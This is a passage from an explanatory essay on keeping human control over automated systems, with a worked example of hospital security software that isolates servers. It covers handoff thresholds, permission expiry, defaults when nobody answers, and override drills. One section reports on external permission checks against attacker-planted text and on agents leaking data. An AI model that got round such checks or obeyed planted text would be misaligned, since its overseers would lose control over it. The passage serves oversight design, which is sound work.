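George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared this with all-or-nothing control in a simulator. Each of 24 drivers made four runs with each method, and in every run the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With all-or-nothing control, pushing the wheel harder than a set limit gave the driver full authority. The automation began to take authority back only after the force had stayed below that limit for more than a second.

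Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner with shared control and kept a slightly larger safety margin. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different indicator of the driver's first response for each method. Drivers also tended to report more control in runs where they reacted more slowly, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a driver can intervene quickly.

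Shared control can go wrong when there is very little time to react. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested 32 drivers in a simulator in which the car ahead braked hard. In some takeovers the driver got full control at once, and in others the automation kept a fixed half share. Sharing increased the safety margin on average, but drivers generally braked later, perhaps because they expected the automation to help. In the most urgent situations, several drivers crashed while sharing control. Most drivers still had a larger margin with sharing, so the average doesn't show the serious risk to a few.

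A fixed half share also conflicts with having one holder of authority at a time, since neither side can brake fully alone. A safer version would let the driver's full braking override the automation and end the sharing after a few seconds. Sharing is even harder with all-or-nothing actions, such as disconnecting a server. For a gradual handoff at the hospital, the analyst could take over one server at a time while the software controls the rest.

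### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

If the same threshold moves authority in both directions, small fluctuations around it can cause one handoff after another. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes such a rule. Its software compared a robot's speed towards its goal with an ideal speed, smoothed the difference, and switched control between the operator and the software whenever the result exceeded a limit. In a pilot test, it switched too often to be practical. The researchers attribute this to oversensitivity. Smoothing may also have contributed, because the smoothed difference stays high for a while after a switch and can trigger another before whoever took over has had time to correct the robot's speed.

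The remedy is to make returning control harder than taking it, which engineers call hysteresis. Suppose the hospital's software takes over a group of servers when it estimates more than a 30 per cent risk that an attack is spreading, and returns them only after the estimate has stayed below 10 per cent for ten minutes. The figures in the table are invented.

| Minute | Estimated risk | Holder with one threshold at 30% | Holder with separate thresholds |
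|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | Analyst | Analyst |
| 2 | 33% | Software | Software |
| 4 | 28% | Analyst | Software |
| 6 | 32% | Software | Software |
| 8 | 27% | Analyst | Software |
| 10 | 31% | Software | Software |
| 12 | 18% | Analyst | Software |
| 14 | 9% | Analyst | Software; ten-minute count starts |
| 16 | 12% | Analyst | Software; count stops |
| 18 | 8% | Analyst | Software; count restarts |
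| 28 | 4% | Analyst | Analyst |

A single threshold causes six handoffs in 12 minutes, and no analyst could understand the attack in the two minutes between them. Separate thresholds cause only two handoffs in the whole period, but the software holds authority for 26 minutes instead of six. The gap between the thresholds should therefore be wider than the estimate's ordinary fluctuations, but not much wider. The thresholds should also govern only automatic handoffs, so that the analyst can take control at any time. If the analyst takes control while the risk is above 30 per cent, the software must not immediately take it back.

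When a shift of authority is reversible, the person and the software may keep overriding each other. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tried to prevent this in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) by giving the software information about the operator. They used a camera to estimate whether the operator was looking at the screen, and a program to infer where the operator was trying to go. The software did not hand control to someone who was looking away, or take it from someone who was deliberately exploring.

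Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site with both this version and an earlier one that lacked the information. The new version reduced conflicts, and average collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run. Ten people had no collisions with the new version, compared with five with the earlier one. The time to finish the task did not change significantly. A hospital could similarly check whether the analyst is already working on a server before its software acts on that server.

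Frequent switching isn't always harmful. In the main experiment of the 2019 robot study, which used an improved rule with 16 people, control changed hands an average of 13.6 times per run when both the person and the software could switch it, 10.4 times when only the person could, and 3.1 times when only the software could. People finished soonest when both could switch, although they had done the person-only runs seven months earlier and may have improved since. Frequent handoffs probably do more harm at a security desk, because an analyst may need minutes to understand an attack, whereas a robot operator can see the effect of a handoff at once.

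### Overrides and limits outside the AI

An override should work whatever the automated system does. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could bring the nose up, but MCAS kept pushing it down again. The draft rules for autonomous ships that Christensen and colleagues followed require that operators can override the navigation system at all times and take control immediately, and they prohibit the system from changing the voyage plan without approval. At the hospital, the analyst's command should go straight to the network equipment, by a route that works even if the monitoring software has crashed or the attack has disabled ordinary logins.

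Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, likewise wants permission checks kept outside the AI, where text planted by an attacker can't influence them. Oktenli also wants the checks to consider the sequence of actions as well as each step.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a check of this kind on records of what AI agents had done. Once an agent has read data, their program requires approval for any action that could send data to an unapproved destination. In 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify the harmful action, the program would have required approval every time. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have required it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the program would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule.

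All 11 additional cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data, so the result depends heavily on that one choice. Asking a person for approval also doesn't guarantee that a dangerous action will be stopped, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. An outside check is more dependable when it blocks certain actions outright, as the hospital's network would block an attempt to isolate the intensive-care servers.

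### Permissions that expire

People often grant authority for one purpose and forget to withdraw it. An expiry date makes somebody decide whether to renew it. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes that security teams record such decisions in a table, with a row for each kind of work in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. It cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41 per cent of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, and 39 per cent used it informally with no policy. The hospital's row for isolating servers might read as follows.

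| Zeltser's column | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | May read all logs; may isolate a server for 15 minutes, up to three an hour, never intensive care; may reconnect one only for a cause on an approved list |
| Accountable person | Head of information security |
| Gate | The analyst on duty can override at any time and must approve any other reconnection |
| Residual risk | A ward may miss a result; staff telephone urgent results while a server is isolated |
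| Reevaluation trigger | Any wrong isolation or change of AI model; expires on 31 March 2027 |

The table is a proposal, and no one has shown that it reduces mistakes. Its main advantage is that everyone can see in one place what the AI may do and who answers for it. It also needs enforcement, because the AI keeps its access after a row expires if its password still works. A permission could also lapse automatically in the middle of an attack, so the hospital should warn the accountable person well before the expiry date.

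### An isolation that lasts 15 minutes

At 2:10 a.m. the hospital's monitoring software detects rapid encryption on server 14, which holds radiology reports. This triggers the software to save the server's network settings and isolate the server, under a permission that lasts until 2:25. The software then pages Ruth Adler, the analyst on duty.

The message needs to give the situation, the actions taken and the time left. For example, Adler might read that a ward clerk's account changed 340 files in a minute, that the software has isolated server 14 and done nothing else, that radiology can't open reports, and that a decision is due by 2:25. The message should also list what the software could not determine, such as whether the intruder has reached another server. A briefing like this addresses the failure on the second Lion Air flight, whose crew did not know what the previous crew had learned.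 Little evidence favours one format over another, but the operators in the maritime trial would probably want it short.

If Adler replies "I have server 14", the software confirms and stops acting on the server. This completes the handback, and Adler can then keep the server isolated, reconnect it or call for help. If Adler hasn't replied by 2:25, the software checks the evidence again and follows rules people agreed on beforehand.

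| What the software finds at 2:25 | What it does |
|---|---|
| Signs of an attack remain | Renews the isolation once, until 2:40, and pages a second named analyst |
| The cause was on a list of harmless ones, such as a scheduled backup | Releases the server by restoring its saved settings, and tells Adler |
| The evidence is unclear | Escalates to the head of information security and keeps the server isolated until 2:40 |

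Server 14 can stay isolated after 2:40, when the software loses its authority to isolate or reconnect anything. If the server came back online at that moment, an attacker would only have to wait half an hour. The hospital has to decide separately what happens to the server if nobody has answered by then.

### What silence should mean

Silence can mean that Adler agrees, is asleep, is already working on the attack or never received the message. The software can't distinguish these cases, so it should never record silence as approval. It still needs a default, because leaving the server alone also has consequences.

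Oktenli wants a high-stakes military action to wait a limited time for authorisation, then stop if none is given. That is sensible for a missile strike, because a mistaken attack is irreversible. But inaction can also do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped. Whether the default should be to act or to stop depends on how much harm each would do.

Let *q* be the chance that the attack is real, *L* the harm that another 15 minutes of isolation would prevent if it is, and *h* the harm that isolation does per minute. Keeping the server isolated is better on average if

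*qL* > 15*h*

Suppose *q* is 0.7 and *L* is 100 units. If few people need radiology reports at night and *h* is 1, isolation prevents 70 units of harm and causes 15, so the server should stay isolated. If the server holds medication charts and *h* is 10, isolation still prevents 70 units but causes 150, so reconnecting is better. Making the files read-only might be better than either, because nurses could still see the charts.

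Either default can still be disastrous in a particular case, so the hospital should choose one for each server in advance, together with the wards that use the server, and tell the analysts which default applies. An analyst who wrongly believes that a server will stay isolated if nobody responds may see no need to hurry.

### Testing the override with drills

A plan like this can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a phone on silent or an expired password. A drill is the most direct way to find these problems. The security team could start a harmless program that encrypts dummy files on a test server, at an hour the analyst doesn't expect, and time the response. Surprise matters because the airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues responded much worse to emergencies they didn't expect.

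Timing of an override should continue until the override has worked and the service is back. Someone has to check that the network equipment carried out the command, that the server reconnects and that its files open. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that rollback should be a tested recovery procedure, not an informal instruction to restore an earlier version. Recovery may need the old settings, the right versions of other programs and a way to convert data that has changed since.

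Some drills should remove something the plan relies on. The team could disconnect the monitoring software to see whether the analyst can still control the network, or keep the first analyst from answering to see whether the page reaches the second analyst. It could also put a mistake in the software's briefing, such as the wrong server number, to see whether the analyst notices. The practice may also help, since Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mistakes about which mode their car was in.

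Suppose ten drills take 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 31 minutes from the page to a working override. The average is 9.4 minutes, well within the 15-minute isolation, but one response took more than twice the time allowed. The team should find out why before the next drill. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the override fails less than one time in ten, the hospital would need 29 successful drills in a row. At one drill a fortnight, that would take more than a year. If the hospital changes the software, the staff rota or the network in that time, some earlier drills will no longer count.
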